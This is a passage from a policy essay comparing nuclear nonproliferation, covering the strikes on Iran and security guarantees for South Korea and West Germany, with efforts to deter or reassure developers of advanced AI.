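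None of this proves that Iran is building a weapon. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly points out that 440.9 kilograms is the amount from June 2025, not a current inventory, and that failing to verify where uranium is doesn't show that anyone has diverted it. But a government trying to deter Iran now knows less about when to act. American and Israeli officials say that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to a deep site called Pickaxe Mountain, which inspectors have never visited. Trump said in September 2026 that the United States had detected activity there, according to Khaama Press' *Trump Warns Iran Over Possible US Strike on Pickaxe Mountain*. On 26 November he said that he would certainly bomb the site if strikes resumed, but that "we haven't seen any real activity there".

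After a government carries out a threat, the loss of access can outweigh the gain in credibility. Suppose a government has a 0.9 chance of noticing renewed weapons work, a 0.8 chance of acting on what it finds and a 0.7 chance of succeeding. The probability of intervention (q) is then about 0.50. If an attack lowers the chance of noticing to 0.5, q falls to 0.28. Even if everyone becomes certain that the government would act again, q rises only to 0.35.

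The intentions of Iran's leaders are less clear than their losses. American intelligence agencies think the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, is more willing to build nuclear weapons than his father was, according to Gulf News' *Iran's new leader Mojtaba Khamenei seen as more hawkish on nuclear arms*. His father had issued a religious ruling against them, and the son has not said publicly whether it still holds. Sözcü's *ABD'nin başlattığı savaş, kabusunu gerçeğe dönüştürüyor* reports that in November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called for Iran to consider leaving the NPT.

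Both sides of Iran's debate over building a bomb cite the threat of further attacks. Supporters say that Iran has already suffered for its nuclear programme and needs something to deter the next war, citing North Korea. Opponents warn that trying to build a bomb would bring new strikes before it was finished. In October there was still no sign of a final decision, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report.

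Iran has also used what remains of its programme to bargain. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes how a country can gain influence from a nuclear programme without building a weapon. Iranian officials have reportedly been willing to discuss diluting the uranium as part of a deal to lift sanctions, though they refuse to send it abroad. According to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, Iran said in a joint statement with China and Russia that inspectors could fully return only with credible assurances that attacks and threats would not recur. If that is Iran's real condition, the threat meant to support inspections is part of what keeps inspectors out.

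Eighteen months after the American strikes, it is too early to say whether Iran will follow Iraq's path. Defenders of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) cite the strikes as a precedent. The strikes show that a state will act pre-emptively and can do serious damage, but they do not yet show that it can end a programme this way.

### Whether protection reduces the wish for a bomb

A promise of protection is the closest nuclear counterpart to assurance, since a country that trusts a powerful ally has less need to match its rival's weapons. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combines a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. It finds that security guarantees make the countries that receive them significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

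South Korea's behaviour fairly closely followed the strength of the American promise to defend it. In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 of its troops, and President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons programme soon afterwards. He was reacting to doubts about American protection, while North Korea remained as hostile as before. The United States then used both threats and renewed promises to stop him, so the case supports the view that assurance works but can't separate its effect from that of the threats.

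*Nuclear Politics*, by Debs and Monteiro, reaches a similar conclusion from the histories of 16 countries. Countries that face no serious threat or have reliable protection don't want the bomb. Weak countries without protection may want it badly, but they seldom get it, because their enemies can stop them. The pair's earlier article, *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), classifies each country by how threatened it was, how powerful it was compared with its enemies, and how well its allies protected it. These judgements are open to challenge, because a researcher who knows that a country built the bomb may find it easier to decide that its ally was unreliable.

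Security guarantees didn't always prevent a country from starting a nuclear weapons programme. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha, 2017) finds that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each went some way towards nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite having an American guarantee. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy) studies West Germany's pursuit of the bomb between 1954 and 1969 and suggests that a protector may also need to threaten to abandon its ally. Protection gave these countries less reason to build a bomb, and the United States could threaten to withdraw it if they tried.

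Researchers can't simply compare protected countries with unprotected ones, because protectors don't choose their allies at random. Suppose that ten protected countries face a serious threat and three of them pursue a bomb, while ten unprotected countries face no threat and one does. The comparison would suggest that protection triples the chance of pursuit, even if six of the threatened countries would have pursued a bomb without it. The comparison can also make protection look more effective than it is, if protectors favour countries that already intend to stay non-nuclear. Phillips adds in *Securing guarantees* that a country's progress towards a bomb can itself win it a firmer commitment, so the guarantee may be a result of the programme.

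A guarantee can also stop restraining a country many years after the country accepted it, if the protector comes to seem less willing to act on it. Dalton (2026) reports that some officials, politicians and analysts in allied capitals such as Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw are again discussing the merits of having their own nuclear weapons.

These promises work differently from the assurance in the payoff example, where a third party stops the reckless rival. The Soviet Union still had nuclear weapons that could destroy West Germany, but the United States promised to respond to a Soviet attack, which made it safer for West Germany to go without a bomb. So there is good evidence that governments will give up a dangerous technology if somebody else protects them from a rival that has it, but this is only indirect evidence about developers who want somebody to stop the rival from building it.

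### What carries over to AI

| | Nuclear weapons programmes | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium and count centrifuges, if a government lets them in | Outsiders can see large data centres, but not how capable the models inside are |
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies, including at least a dozen American laboratories |
| Civilian value | Reactors generate electricity, but a bomb earns nothing | The same model can serve paying customers and do dangerous research |
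| Speed | Iraq was still short of a bomb ten years after Osirak | The leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart |
| Rebuilding | The knowledge survives an attack, but a country has to replace scarce material and special plants | Developers can copy a trained model, but advanced chips are hard to replace |

The lesson about acting early still holds, but it gives little reason to expect threats to stop today's leading AI developers. They already run large programmes, so they resemble Pakistan more than the countries that never started. A third party could still influence governments and companies that haven't yet built advanced models. A threat might also deter an existing developer from taking a distinct new step, such as handing its research over to AI systems, if it came before the developer had reorganised around that step. But AI research is being automated gradually,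 so there may be little time left to make such a threat early.

Miller's argument also depends on the target being able to avoid the punishment. The United States offered support to countries that gave up the bomb. Commercial AI could give an enforcer the kind of influence that civilian nuclear power did, because a company that needs foreign chips and customers has a lot to lose, as long as it can keep them by staying below the trigger. But the US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips restricts Chinese companies however carefully they train their models. The United States is therefore using up the leverage that their dependence provides without asking for restraint in return.

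Researchers studying AI commitments should be as careful as Miller was with sanctions. If a government made a believable commitment and no developer crossed the threshold for action, the commitment might have worked perfectly or changed nothing. To help tell which, researchers could compare developers that depended heavily on that government with similar ones that didn't, before and after the announcement. The comparison would be rough because there are only a few leading developers.

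The record of attacks applies less well to AI, mostly because AI moves faster. A six-month delay to an AI project might decide which country came first, whereas delaying Iraq's programme by several years settled nothing. An attacker that cared only about the next year could reasonably ignore a long-term backlash like the one that followed Osirak, but with AI the backlash might come much sooner. Iran's enriched uranium is hard to find because it takes up so little space, and a trained model takes up less and can exist in several places at once. A developer with hidden copies and enough spare chips could resume within weeks, with its government now determined to keep outsiders away. The parallel is stronger for chip supply, because a state can rebuild a damaged data centre faster than it can replace advanced chips that nobody will sell it.

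Losing sight of a project would also matter more with AI than it has with Iran's nuclear programme. Before the first war, inspectors could estimate how much enriched uranium Iran had, but they can't say where it is now. Nobody has a comparable measure of a rival's AI. A government that attacked an AI project could therefore destroy its best source of information about the project just when it most needed to know whether the work was continuing.

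A promise to stop rivals might affect AI companies less than security guarantees affected American allies. South Korea wanted a bomb mainly for security, so protection removed most of its reason to build one. AI developers also want profits, and many expect their models to do a lot of good. Stopping a reckless rival would remove their fear of that rival but leave those other reasons for speed. The West German case suggests combining the promise with something that whoever makes it can withdraw, such as computing power or market access.

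Threats from a determined government may work better on its own AI developers than American threats did on allies' nuclear programmes, because a government has more control over companies at home than the United States had over its allies. Threats would probably work less well between the United States and China, because neither country depends on an outside protector as South Korea and West Germany did.
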